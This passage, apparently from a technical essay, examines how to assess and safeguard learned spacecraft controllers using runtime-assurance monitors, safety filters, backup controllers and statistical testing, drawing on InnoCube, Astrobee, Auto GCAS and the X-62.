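The objection does show that "as strictly as hardware" is ambiguous, because hardware standards are stricter on paper than in practice. A project that flies without a spare wheel to save money or time would be inconsistent if it refused every such compromise for software. But it would have one good reason to be somewhat stricter with a network. After a hardware failure, engineers can often identify the weak part and improve the next one. The naval team never established why Astrobee missed its dock, so it had no clear fault to correct.

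### The comparison with people and existing software

A learned controller should be compared with the software and staff that missions have now, not with perfection. NASA lost Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 with conventional code and human supervision in place. The onboard software was correct, but Space Daily's *NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999* (2026) explains that ground software reported thruster impulses in pound-force-seconds, while the navigation software expected newton-seconds. The navigators therefore worked with impulses 4.45 times too small. Warnings and safeguards also failed, and the spacecraft flew too deep into the Martian atmosphere.

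People also have limited time. Halliwell writes that a medium-sized constellation can face dozens of close-approach warnings a day, more than a team can evaluate one by one. Without automation, the team would realistically make hurried decisions or none, though the automation need not be learning-based.

This comparison is the right one for deciding whether to adopt a controller, but very little data exists for it yet. The best flight data cover 13 turns by InnoCube's network and 13 by a PD law that an engineer had tuned for less demanding work. Operators also want to know more than how often each controller fails. An engineer can calculate the fastest turn that the PD law will command in the ideal case and prepare for it. Even if the two controllers failed equally often, the PD law would be the safer choice because its limits are known.

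### The cost of delay

Strict rules could keep useful software on the ground. Hobbs and colleagues describe a "trust gap", in which operators do not trust learned systems because they have had too little testing, and will not offer them test time without that trust. Landon wants to launch stacks of flat tiles that assemble themselves in orbit. Asked about standards for such autonomous agents, Landon replied, "Maybe we don't need standards" (SatNews, 2026). Halliwell (2026) predicted in a trade magazine that companies which cling to the old ways will fall too far behind to catch up.

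This is a powerful objection to demanding the same methods. If a network needs a measured failure rate before it may fly, and only flight can supply one, it will stay on the ground. Demanding the same outcome can instead lead to earlier flights, because a team that can stop a bad controller can risk trying it sooner. Hobbs and colleagues argue that onboard monitors and limits allow tests near the edge of a system's operating range, where the data are most valuable. They also think many valuable autonomous missions will remain too risky without mature safeguards of this kind.

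Safeguards also take time to build, and one that interrupts a landing at the wrong moment can cause the loss it was meant to prevent. Landon's remark is most persuasive when applied to detailed design requirements. Regulators who prescribed a particular design today would be generalising from a few short flights. If they required an outcome instead, designers would be free to find better ways to achieve it.

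Brookings suggests authorising AI decisions in advance within set limits, and compares this to the automatic safety systems of nuclear power plants, which do not wait for human approval. The comparison is helpful but understates the risk of AI control. A reactor's protection system has a narrow job, such as shutting the reactor down, which engineers chose because it is safe. Its closest equivalent on a spacecraft is safe mode. A controller with permission to steer can do many things, some of them dangerous.

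### A better controller with rare, unexplained failures

The premises are easier to judge on cases where they might give the wrong answer. One such case is a hypothetical satellite that makes 20 turns a day for five years, 36,500 in all, and takes a picture after each. Its conventional controller misses 5 per cent of the pictures and never endangers the satellite. A learned controller misses only 1 per cent, but once in 10,000 turns it sets the satellite tumbling, for no reason that anyone can find. It fits the description of machine learning that *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* quotes from John Launchbury of DARPA, the American defence research agency: "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable".

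Over five years, the operator should expect between three and four tumbles. The chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^36,500 ≈ 0.97

Suppose safe mode recovers the satellite from 99 tumbles in 100. The chance of losing the satellite during the mission is then about 3.6 per cent. Since this could happen early or late, the expected loss of pictures is about half that, or 1.8 per cent, and the learned controller is still about 2 percentage points ahead. If safe mode recovers the satellite from only 90 tumbles in 100, the chance of losing it rises to about 31 per cent, the expected loss of pictures rises to 16 per cent, and the learned controller is 12 points behind.

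The network is the same in both calculations, and its advantage depends on how well the spacecraft recovers. The third premise is therefore slightly too strong. Engineers don't need a full explanation of a failure if they have limited its effects and tested the recovery. They sometimes accept unexplained hardware faults on this basis.

Relying on the figure of 1 in 10,000 would be unwise, however. An unexplained failure may depend on a condition that becomes more common as the satellite ages, in which case the early record would understate the later failure rate. An average failure rate is also irrelevant to a crew, or to a lander that gets one attempt.

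### A last resort on a failing spacecraft

Suppose a spacecraft is spinning out of control and every conventional remedy has failed. A learned controller that works one time in three is worth trying, even if nobody understands why it works. The second premise appears to rule this out, because the consequence of failure is the loss of the spacecraft. The premise gives the right answer only if "consequence" means the difference between the outcome of failure and what would have happened anyway, which is very small here.

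NASA applied similar reasoning to hardware when it sent Link to Swift. The telescope's orbit was decaying, and Swift was due to re-enter within months. The rescue was developed in about a year, and the head of the agency's astrophysics division called it "high-risk, high-reward". A longer schedule would have allowed more time to test the wheels.

The exception is narrow even for Link, because once its thrusters had restored control, an unproven network would have endangered a stable spacecraft. A last-resort controller is likely to face conditions outside its training, since a spacecraft can fail in more ways than a simulator includes. Neither the naval team nor the InnoCube team has published an in-orbit test with a permanently failed actuator.

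Much of the rigour should go into the switch that hands control to the learned controller. Suppose that 5 per cent of missions reach a hopeless emergency and that the learned controller saves half of them, a gain of 2.5 percentage points. If the software that detects emergencies also raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of missions, and the controller then destroys half of those healthy spacecraft, the loss is 0.5 points. At about 5 per cent false alarms, the whole benefit disappears. An unreliable controller is therefore acceptable in this role only if the switch is reliable. If there is time, operators on the ground can decide whether to hand over control instead.

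### One policy on 1,000 satellites

There is also a case for holding learned controllers to a higher standard than hardware, because one flawed policy can fail across a whole fleet. Starlink has about two-thirds of all active satellites by Brookings' count, and Halliwell puts the total at about 16,000, so one operator already has more than 10,000 satellites, not counting any of the million that Gough reports for Starmind.

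If each satellite in a fleet of 1,000 has an independent 1 per cent chance per year of a fatal hardware fault, the operator loses about 10 a year and almost never more than 20. If the hardware is perfect, but there is a 1 per cent chance per year of an event that makes the shared policy destroy every satellite, the average loss is again 10 a year. However, the operator then loses no satellites in 99 years out of 100 and the whole fleet in the other year. Assessing one satellite at a time would give both designs the same score.

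Conventional software and bad batches of components can also cause common-cause failures, so they are a reason to assess consequences for the whole fleet, not to single out learned controllers. Under the second premise, a policy that flies on 1,000 satellites must therefore meet a higher standard than the same policy on one, without any separate rule for AI. The assessment should also include damage to others, because 1,000 dead satellites cannot manoeuvre to avoid collisions.

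A fleet's one advantage is that it accumulates experience quickly. With the imaging controller from the earlier example, 1,000 satellites would make 20,000 turns a day, about two of which would end in a tumble. A problem that might occur once in 500 days on one satellite would be obvious within a week. An operator who first installed the policy on ten satellites would see a tumble about every 50 days and could withdraw the policy before the other 990 were at risk.

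A gradual introduction of this kind works for conditions that affect satellites one at a time, such as wear in a wheel. It gives no warning of events that affect them all at once, such as a severe solar storm or a faulty update to shared navigation data. An operator could guard against those by keeping part of the fleet on a conventional controller, or by making sure every satellite can fall back on one that does not share the policy's weaknesses.

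## Monitors, safety filters and backup controllers

A backup controller helps only if something on board can detect, often within seconds, that the main controller is about to cause harm. The usual method is runtime assurance, in which a learned controller proposes each command and a simpler, verified component decides what the actuators receive. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes runtime assurance as the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers, until engineers can prove the properties of the neural networks themselves.

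### One control cycle with a monitor

In each cycle, the network reads the state estimate and proposes a command, as it would without a monitor. The monitor uses the same estimate and the proposed command to predict the state the spacecraft would reach a moment later. If that state is safe, the command passes unchanged. Otherwise, the system alters the command or replaces it with one from a backup controller. These steps do not depend on how the network chose its command, so the same monitor could supervise a network, a PD law or a human pilot.

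The hard part is working out which states are safe, because a vehicle can be within every limit and still be beyond saving. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The same thing can happen more slowly in orbit. One of their simulations has a 50-kilogram spacecraft with half a newton of thrust, which can brake at 0.01 metres per second squared. Leaving orbital effects aside, the distance it needs to stop is

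distance = speed² / (2 × 0.01)

The spacecraft needs 50 metres to stop from 1 metre per second, and 112 metres from 1.5 metres per second. If it is 100 metres from its target and closing at 1.5 metres per second, it has not broken any rule about contact, but it can no longer stop in time, so the monitor has to act before that point.

Engineers can calculate the region of safe states on the ground and have the monitor check that the spacecraft stays inside it. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre from the predicted state and check that it ends in a safe state without breaking a limit on the way. The first method needs less onboard computing, but the safe region becomes intractable to calculate for complicated vehicles. The second is easier to set up, but its predictions become less accurate the further ahead they reach.

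### From Simplex to the F-16

The idea goes back to the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s so that engineers could try new control software without endangering the system it controlled. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes Simplex as pairing a high-performance controller with a verified baseline controller that takes over when safety is threatened. The backup is simple enough to verify and deliberately different from the main controller, unlike Ariane 5's two reference units, which failed together because they ran the same program.

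The best-known example in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began fitting to F-16 fighters in 2014. The pilot is the untrusted controller. The system continuously predicts the path of one fixed recovery manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull-up, and compares it with a terrain map. When the predicted path comes too close to the ground, the system flies the manoeuvre. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

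Hobbs, Mote and colleagues rank the requirements for the automatic ground collision avoidance system as "do no harm", "do not interfere" and then preventing collisions. This order proved critical to the system's acceptance. During development, one pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) uses "nuisance" for interventions that are unnecessary, badly timed or disruptive. In 1995, researchers tested when an intervention stops being a nuisance by having pilots dive at the ground and start a recovery when they felt they had to. The designers decided that an intervention is not a nuisance if it comes in the last 1.5 seconds before a recovery would scrape the terrain.

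Auto GCAS contains no machine learning, so its record supports only the use of a monitor. A conscious pilot almost never flies toward the ground, but a badly trained network might push against a limit in every control cycle, and the monitor would then have to intervene far more often.

### Cutting off the controller

The simplest response to a broken limit is to switch the controller off, which is what InnoCube's Safety Cage would have done. Djebko and colleagues built it in two parts. The first is a set of hard limits on the wheels, which operators can change by radio. The wheel speed limit was initially 1,000 revolutions per minute, or 500 for the wheel on the satellite's long axis, and later rose to 1,500 and 700. The limit on how fast a wheel could change speed was eventually 100 revolutions per minute per second, or about 0.6 millinewton-metres of torque.

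The second part is the independent monitor, which runs in parallel with the control loop and checks the telemetry against the limits, including the limit of 20 degrees per second on the satellite's rotation. If a limit is exceeded, the satellite goes idle until an operator resets the system, and its wheels are eventually powered off.

The wheel-speed caps do more than protect the wheels, because they bound how fast the wheels can spin the satellite. If everything starts at rest, the fastest rotation is

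wheel inertia × wheel speed / satellite inertia

With the final caps, this gives about 12 degrees per second for two of the axes and 24 for the long axis. Under the original cap of 500 revolutions per minute, the long axis could have reached only about 17. After the operators relaxed the caps, keeping that axis below 20 degrees per second therefore depended on the monitor. The torque limit gave the monitor more time to act, because the satellite would take almost six seconds to pass 20 degrees per second, compared with under two at full torque.

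A satellite that is spinning when it goes idle keeps spinning. Going idle is still safe for InnoCube because solar panels on all its long sides generate more power than it uses, even while it tumbles. The computer described in *Learning in Orbit* could also lose power harmlessly, since a separate microcontroller controlled its supply and could still send basic telemetry. A cut-off suits experiments like these, which can end early without much loss. On a communications satellite, each intervention would interrupt the service until someone on the ground restored it.

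### Changing the command as little as possible

A filter leaves the network in charge and alters only the dangerous part of its command. Designers first define a margin, h, which is positive inside the limit and zero on it. A control barrier function is a margin for which the actuators can always satisfy the condition

dh/dt ≥ −α h

The left side is the rate at which the margin h changes, and α is a positive number that the designers choose. The margin can shrink no faster than α times its current value, so it can't shrink at all at the limit, where h is zero.

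InnoCube did not fly such a filter, but its published figures make a convenient illustration. Take one axis with a moment of inertia of 0.0428 kg·m² and the limit of 20 degrees per second, which is 0.349 radians per second. If the satellite rotates at a rate ω, the margin is h = 0.349 − ω. A torque u in the direction of the spin reduces the margin at a rate of u/0.0428, so the condition becomes

u ≤ α × 0.0428 × (0.349 − ω)

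With α = 0.1 per second and a rotation rate of 0.30 radians per second, or about 17 degrees per second, this gives

u ≤ 0.1 × 0.0428 × 0.049 ≈ 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ newton-metres

That is about a tenth of the wheel's maximum of 2 × 10⁻³, so the filter cuts a full-torque command to about a tenth. Commands below the cap and braking commands pass unchanged. Even if the network kept commanding full torque, the margin would shrink by only a tenth each second. The satellite would reach 19 degrees per second after ten seconds and would never quite reach 20.

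The choice of α is a compromise. At 0.1 per second, the filter would restrict even a motionless satellite to three-quarters of full torque, slowing turns that would never come near the limit. At 1 per second, it would intervene only once the satellite reached about 17 degrees per second. Above 1 per second, a command that the wheel holds for a full one-second cycle could carry the satellite past the limit.

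When there are several axes and limits, the filter solves a small optimisation problem in every cycle. It picks the command closest to the network's from those that satisfy all the conditions.

A related design has flown on an aircraft. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, fitted one to the X-62, a modified F-16, in September 2024. Their filter blends two commands:

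command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

As the margin falls to zero, λ rises from almost 0 to 1, and the aircraft gradually shifts into a level turn away from the danger. Over five flights and 14 test points, a human pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. In the altitude test, the pilot pushed towards a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then a floor of 18,700 feet, and the aircraft stayed between them.

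The team reports success on every test point, but the aircraft exceeded its 4 g load limit by a fraction of a g. The software enforced that limit only by capping the command, which is enough in the team's simplified model, where the load never overshoots. The real overshoot did no harm at 4 g, but a designer who relied on the model would have set the limit too close to the point of damage.

The evidence for spacecraft comes mainly from simulation. *Control Barrier Functions for Safe Free-Flying Robotic Spacecraft Operations* (2026) simulates a robotic spacecraft capturing a tumbling target. The researchers switched off the conventional controllers' own constraints to produce unsafe commands. The controllers then broke the safety limits when run alone but respected them when the safety filter was on. This shows that the filter can restrain a bad controller in simulation, but gives no reason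 to prefer the filter to a conventional controller with its constraints switched on.

### Switching to a backup

In the third design, which is closest to Simplex, another controller takes over. Hobbs and colleagues' 2026 paper on spacecraft testing distinguishes backups that only get the vehicle out of danger from backups that can also complete the mission. Safe mode and the F-16's pull-up are the first kind.

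InnoCube already had a candidate backup controller, its PD law. In the ideal case, that law brakes whenever the satellite's rotation about one axis exceeds roughly 8 degrees per second. If the monitor had switched to the PD law at, for example, 18 degrees per second, the law would have slowed the satellite and then finished the turn. The Safety Cage would have left the satellite spinning and waiting for an operator.

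When Astrobee's first docking attempt failed, the robot switched from the network to its standard controller. This is the only published case of a safeguard taking over from a learned controller in flight. The standard controller was already proven in daily use, which made it a better backup than a new one that had never flown.

Designers also have to decide when the main controller gets control back. If this happens as soon as the danger has passed, the system may switch rapidly between the two controllers and wear out the actuators. Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the ground. On Astrobee, an operator started the second attempt.

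A backup controller does not always have to be verified. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) combines a main controller and a backup for aircraft collision avoidance, neither of which is reliable. Before the main controller's command is carried out, the backup must propose a complete sequence of commands to follow it, and a monitor checks that the sequence stays safe indefinitely. If the backup can't find a safe sequence, the aircraft follows the last one that passed. Engineers have to trust the monitor and its model of the aircraft, but they don't have to trust either controller.

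| | Cut-off | Filter | Switch to a backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response at the limit | Controller off, actuators idle | Smallest sufficient change to the command | Another controller takes over |
| Effect on the mission | Stops until an operator acts | Continues, perhaps more slowly | Continues if the backup can do the job |
| What engineers must trust | Sensors, limits and the idle state | Sensors, limits and the model of the spacecraft | Sensors, limits, the timing of the switch, and the backup or a checker |
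| If a wheel sticks at full torque | Can cut power to the wheel | Cannot help, because the wheel ignores commands | Helps only if the backup can manage without the wheel |
| Example | InnoCube's Safety Cage | The X-62's blended filter | Astrobee's standard controller |

The designs can be combined. InnoCube's caps on wheel speed and torque were already a crude filter in front of the cut-off.

### A watchdog and guardrails in shadow mode

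The Air Force Research Laboratory used guardrails and a watchdog as safeguards on its satellite. The guardrails monitor the vehicle's state and the network's output, and are meant to intervene near a set boundary. The watchdog checks for situations in which the network has not been verified, so that a backup can take over before anything goes wrong.

The watchdog that Hobbs and colleagues describe reads the network's activations, the intermediate numbers between its inputs and its output. The team used simulated flights to fit a statistical model that relates these numbers to the probability of keeping the sensor both within 30 degrees of its target direction and at least 45 degrees from the Sun. A separate score indicates how much the current situation differs from the simulated flights.

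On the flight data, the watchdog's prediction began to fall at about 900 seconds. The satellite stopped meeting the first requirement at about 1,250 seconds, so the warning came nearly six minutes early, which would be ample time to switch to a backup.

Switching to a backup would have been a mistake, however, because the network was correctly turning the sensor away from the Sun. When the Sun is less than 15 degrees from the target direction, no attitude can satisfy both requirements, so any backup would also have missed one of them. The watchdog correctly predicted that the mission would fall short, but that is different from predicting a network error. A simple geometric calculation based on the Sun's path could have predicted the same conflict without using any data from inside the network. The watchdog would be more valuable if it could warn of failures that can't be predicted from geometry,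 but none occurred on this flight. Its score for unfamiliar situations also stayed low throughout, so the flight did not test its ability to detect them.

Both safeguards ran in shadow mode, meaning that their responses were recorded during the flight but could not affect the satellite. This is a sensible first step because a false alarm does no harm, and the recordings can show how often a monitor would have intervened and whether it keeps up with real sensor data. However, they cannot show whether an intervention would have worked, because the satellite continues on its unguarded path after the point where a guardrail would have changed a command. Shadow mode also doesn't test the switch to the backup controller or the backup's ability to recover from the satellite's state at that point.

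The laboratory's release introduces the two systems with the words "To ensure mission safety", which is misleading because neither system could intervene. Hobbs and colleagues leave the guardrail results to a later paper. They also mention a restriction that matters for this satellite, which is that a guardrail that receives only the network's waypoints cannot directly limit torque or rotation speed and tends to intervene more often than necessary.

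### Docking with the filter on and off

The most detailed measurements of how a filter affects a learned spacecraft controller come from simulated docking. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 networks on docking tasks and a simpler pendulum task. In the docking tasks, a small spacecraft starts 100 to 150 metres from another and must come within 20 metres at no more than 0.2 metres per second. On the way, it must obey a speed limit that is about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres and falls as it gets closer.

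The team trained some networks with runtime assurance active and tested each with it on and off. The table gives the share of successful dockings for networks trained with PPO and a monitor that simulated the backup controller's path before switching to it. "Penalised" means the network lost reward during training whenever the backup took over.

| Task and training | Monitor on | Monitor off |
|---|---|---|
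| Two dimensions, not penalised | 92% | 34% |
| Two dimensions, penalised | 73% | 46% |
| Three dimensions, not penalised | 50% | 44% |
| Three dimensions, penalised | 89% | 92% |

The networks in the first row had come to depend on the monitor. They had never encountered the consequences of approaching too fast, because the backup always intervened. If the monitor failed in flight, such a network would be much more dangerous than its record suggested. Penalising interventions reduced the dependence in two dimensions and removed it in three, where the monitor also caused almost no loss of successful dockings. Which networks became dependent varied partly with the random numbers used to start their training.

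The table counts only dockings, but the networks' average scores give some idea of how much they broke the speed limit. A network loses at least 0.1 points for each step it spends speeding, and nothing else in the published scoring can take away more than a few points in total. The networks in the first row averaged 2 points with the monitor on and −22 with it off, so without it they must have broken the speed limit repeatedly. More surprisingly, the networks in the third row averaged −33 with the monitor on. If the published scoring is complete, they were speeding for many steps, though perhaps only slightly. Hamilton and colleagues do not discuss this result, and it is a reason to ask for counts of violations as well as success rates.

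The study's best method overall used no monitor during training and instead penalised unsafe behaviour. Training this way is practical only in a simulator, where a crash does no damage, and there are still reasons to use a monitor in flight.

Protecting against disturbances can make a safety filter too restrictive. Breeden and Panagou (2021), in *Guaranteed Safe Spacecraft Docking with Control Barrier Functions*, simulated a docking in low orbit and a landing on an asteroid with a filter designed for the worst disturbance within a stated range. When the real disturbance is milder, the filter still rules out paths that would have been safe. The spacecraft also cannot settle at one exact docking position, so its arrival is guaranteed only to within a tolerance.

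*Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) applies the same combination to a spacecraft that flies around another to inspect it. The review by Lu and colleagues includes a similar filter for capture manoeuvres, which Zhang and colleagues tested in simulation. Lu and colleagues caution that any safety claim depends on its assumptions and on how the team implemented the method.

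### Where runtime assurance fails

A monitor can fail together with the controller it supervises if both use the same sensor. InnoCube's network and Safety Cage both relied on the gyroscopes. Calibration in orbit found an error of 0.76 degrees per second on one axis, which is small compared with a limit of 20 degrees per second. A gyroscope stuck at zero would be far worse, because neither the network nor the Safety Cage could detect a spin from its readings. Auto GCAS checks for missing signals and implausible values, and does not act if a system it relies on has failed. Otherwise, a faulty navigation unit could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground. On InnoCube, the magnetometer could probably provide an independent check. It is too inaccurate for precise pointing, but its readings would oscillate in most fast spins.

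Filters also depend on an accurate model of the spacecraft. In the one-axis illustration, an error in the moment of inertia has little effect, but a disturbance missing from the model breaks the guarantee. A steady torque of 0.02 millinewton-metres, about what InnoCube's magnetism can produce when nothing cancels it, would take the satellite's rotation rate 0.3 degrees per second over the limit if the network kept commanding torque towards it. InnoCube's real wheels sometimes failed to respond to commands for several seconds and then jumped in speed. A filter that assumed the wheels would follow commands could not have prevented this.

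*Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* makes the same point about a system that Abate and colleagues tested on a ground platform. The system's guarantee holds only for the assumed dynamics, actuator limits and range of disturbances, and for a verified set of states to which the backup can return. Using it to capture a satellite would require new models of contact and momentum. Engineers can add a buffer to each limit, but this makes interventions earlier and more frequent.

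Limits can also conflict. For example, an aircraft may be unable to avoid both the ground and a forbidden zone. One experimental system deals with the more urgent danger first, even if the aircraft then enters the zone. Designers can instead combine the limits in a single monitor that searches for a manoeuvre satisfying them all, but this costs more to develop.

False alarms matter more the longer a monitor runs. InnoCube's telemetry once showed the long-axis wheel jumping by 185 revolutions per minute although its speed had not changed. With a cap of 700, the same error at a true speed of 550 could have triggered the shutdown of a healthy controller, unless the monitor ignored isolated readings. Waiting for a second reading would prevent this but add a one-second delay. A monitor that checks once per second makes 86,400 checks a day, so one false alarm per million checks would stop the satellite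 about every 12 days. If operators took half a day to restore it each time, the mission would lose about 4 per cent of its time.

Some phases of a mission have no safe state to fall back on. Auto GCAS does not activate during landings, because the aircraft is meant to fly towards the ground. A spacecraft landing on the Moon can hover only until its fuel runs out, so it needs either a backup controller that can complete the landing or a way to return to orbit. Below some height, it can no longer return to orbit. A backup that can complete the landing is almost as difficult to build as the main controller.

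A monitor can track the vehicle perfectly and still miss that its mission is failing. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* observes that most monitors check for immediate dangers such as collisions, but not whether the vehicle can still complete its task with its remaining resources. The second check matters more for a network that schedules a satellite's work, because taking a series of pictures can drain the battery even if each picture is harmless on its own.

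### How much rigour moves to the monitor

With runtime assurance, engineers don't have to prove that the network will never command something that breaks a stated limit. For the one-axis filter, they would have to verify a single inequality and the model behind it, rather than 11,000 fitted parameters. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues add that verifying the filter gets no harder as the main controller becomes more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat it when they change that controller. A team could therefore retrain its network often without verifying the filter again.

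A monitor doesn't ensure that the network can do its job. It can stop a satellite from spinning too fast, but it can't make the satellite point accurately. If the network keeps triggering its backup, the backup is in effect controlling the satellite. The monitor also protects only against hazards that someone has anticipated and set a limit for.

The less often the network fails, the less reliable the monitor and backup have to be. The hypothetical imaging satellite's network caused between three and four tumbles in five years. To keep the chance of losing the satellite below 1 in 1,000, the monitor and backup together could fail in no more than about 1 in 3,650 of these emergencies. If the network caused a tenth as many tumbles, 1 in 365 would be enough. Improving either the network or the monitor and backup therefore lowers the reliability required of the other, but only if they fail independently.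 A shared gyroscope would undermine that independence, as would training that leaves the network dependent on its monitor.

Engineers also need evidence that the intervention works in orbit, which neither satellite flight provided. InnoCube's operators can change the Safety Cage's limits by radio, so they could test this without a dangerous manoeuvre. They would set the rotation limit below the speed of an ordinary turn, command that turn, and check whether the satellite shuts the controller down as designed.

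## What simulation, testing and proof can show about a network

Engineers can find out how often a network fails, and under what conditions, by running it in a simulator or on real hardware and counting its failures. They can also try to prove mathematically that it cannot fail in a particular way.

### Randomised trials

Lu and colleagues found that most evidence about learned spacecraft controllers comes from simulation. The usual method is a Monte Carlo campaign. Software picks the starting state, target, mass, sensor errors and other conditions at random from set ranges, runs the controller, and records whether it met the requirement. After thousands of runs, the share of successes is a good estimate of the controller's success rate over those ranges.

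Stewart and colleagues tested the Astrobee policies on 10,000 simulated robots and repeated the test with ten sets of random numbers. For the policy that later flew, the 92 per cent success rate had a standard deviation of only 0.17 percentage points across the repeats. The tests therefore measured the success rate in that simulator very precisely, but more runs would not have brought the figure any closer to the success rate on the space station.

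A simulation can predict one quantity accurately and another poorly. Djebko and colleagues simulated the seven turns of their repeated-turn test, using the satellite's initial attitude and rotation from orbit. After settling, the largest error on any axis was 0.87 degrees in simulation and 0.91 in orbit. These figures are close partly because a turn counts as settled only when the error drops below one degree. But settling took up to about three times as long in orbit as in simulation.

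Testing a policy in a second simulator, written by other people, can help reveal whether it has learned to exploit an error in its training simulator, because it should do worse in a simulator without that error. Stewart and colleagues used NASA's Astrobee simulator in this way. Such a test does not reveal problems caused by anything that both simulators leave out.

The success rate also depends on what counts as success. *Comparing Behavioural Cloning and Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Guidance and Control Networks* (2025) counts a trajectory as converged only if its position and velocity errors are below their limits at the same moment. Without the velocity limit, a spacecraft that shot past its target at high speed would count as converged.

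Random trials are particularly good at exposing common faults. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) describes a search for a docking network in which the researchers simulated each candidate on 4,000 random trajectories. Even small networks docked reliably, but keeping the approach safe was harder, and larger networks did not solve that problem.

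Rare combinations of conditions are much easier to miss. Suppose a policy fails only when three independent quantities are all in the worst 5 per cent of their ranges. That happens in 1 in 8,000 runs (0.05³), and a campaign of 10,000 runs has a 29 per cent chance of never producing it. With four such quantities, the combination occurs once in 160,000 runs. Varying one quantity at a time, a common way to study sensitivity, would never produce either combination.

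### Ground tests

Ground tests replace parts of the simulation with real hardware. A thermal-vacuum chamber reproduces the temperatures and near-vacuum of space. Djebko and colleagues used one to measure how InnoCube's gyroscopes and magnetometers behave, so they could add realistic errors to the simulator. They pumped the chamber down to a ten-millionth of atmospheric pressure, cooled the satellite's test model, and then switched off the pumps and coolers because these cause vibration and magnetic interference. The sensors recorded data while the model slowly warmed to room temperature.

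The team kept the data for the temperatures expected in orbit, about −4 to 16 °C, and cut them into one-minute segments. The average reading in each segment gave the slowly changing part of the error, and the scatter around that average gave the random noise. The simulator drew one slow error for each practice turn and fresh noise at every step, with both distributions 20 per cent wider than the measurements. This made the training more realistic, but it did not test the network. The team also had to estimate the flight unit's individual faults in orbit, because a test model cannot show them.

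An air-bearing table tests the controller with real actuators, sensors and delays. Astrobee's granite table allowed movement in only one plane, so it tested the effect of only three of the network's six outputs. The effect of the other three was first tested on a real robot aboard the space station.

Engineers can test all three axes of rotation by mounting a satellite on a spherical air bearing, but gravity then becomes a problem. If InnoCube's centre of mass were a tenth of a millimetre to one side of the pivot, gravity would exert a torque of

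4.2 kg × 9.8 m/s² × 0.0001 m ≈ 0.004 newton-metres

That torque is twice the most the satellite's wheels can exert. The satellite would have to be balanced to within about half a micrometre to reduce the torque to the level of the magnetic disturbance in orbit.

In a processor-in-the-loop test, the flight processor runs the controller while another computer simulates the spacecraft and supplies the sensor readings. This shows whether the network fits in memory, finishes within its control cycle, and produces the same output as it did on the training computer. InnoCube's processor runs at 40 megahertz and has 256 kilobytes of memory, and the team wrote its own code to run the network on it. Such code can easily mix up the order of the inputs or the sign of a torque, and a check on the training computer would not reveal the mistake. The Air Force team used tests of this kind and found an error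 in how its software calculated waypoints. Because the spacecraft is still simulated, these tests can't show how the controller would respond to a wheel fault that the simulation leaves out.

### How much a clean record proves

When a network passes every trial, a simple rule gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible. Suppose it fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. A value of p is implausible if it would make such a clean record less than 5 per cent likely, so the borderline value satisfies

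(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and therefore

p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/n. Showing that a network fails less than once in 1,000 turns therefore takes about 3,000 successful turns. If one of them fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the team needs about 4,700 turns in all.

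InnoCube's flight agent settled all 13 turns in its two test lists. The exact formula, which is better than the approximation for so few trials, gives an upper bound of 21 per cent on the failure rate, so the flight data cannot rule out that the network misses one turn in five. At seven turns per experiment, 3,000 turns would take more than 400 experiments.

Very low failure rates would take too long to demonstrate by testing. Designers of airliners aim for less than one catastrophic failure of a system in a billion flight hours, a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Demonstrating this would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center made the general point in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also argued that using redundant versions of a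 program doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can show by experiment that the versions fail independently at such low rates. Their argument was about conventional software, but it applies equally to a neural network.

Far more risk is acceptable for most spacecraft than for an airliner. But to show that a controller has less than a 1 per cent chance of losing the satellite during a five-year mission, an operator would still need 300 missions without a loss, or 1,500 years of flight. A fleet of 1,000 satellites would accumulate that in 18 months, although their records would not be fully independent.

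Simulators run faster than real time, so even a test of 3 billion simulated hours is conceivable. At one command per second, that test would be about 11,000 times as long as InnoCube's final training run. A large data centre might manage it, but the result would bound the failure rate only in the simulator.

The rule works only if the trials resemble the mission. Suppose that 1 per cent of a satellite's turns happen under a condition missing from the tests, such as a wheel that has just been switched on. The network could pass all 3,000 trials and still fail every one of those turns. Its failure rate would then be 1 in 100, ten times the upper limit given by the rule. Ariane 5's guidance software had a good record on Ariane 4, but none of those flights followed Ariane 5's trajectory.

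Repeated tests can also make a network's record look more extensive than it is. A frozen network gives the same output for the same input, so repeating an identical simulation adds no evidence, and seven runs of the same 120-degree turn provide little evidence about other turns. Retraining produces a new network with no record of its own. Shadow mode, in which the network receives live sensor data but doesn't control the spacecraft, is an easy way to add hours of real data, but only from states that a different controller produced.

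### Bounding a network's output

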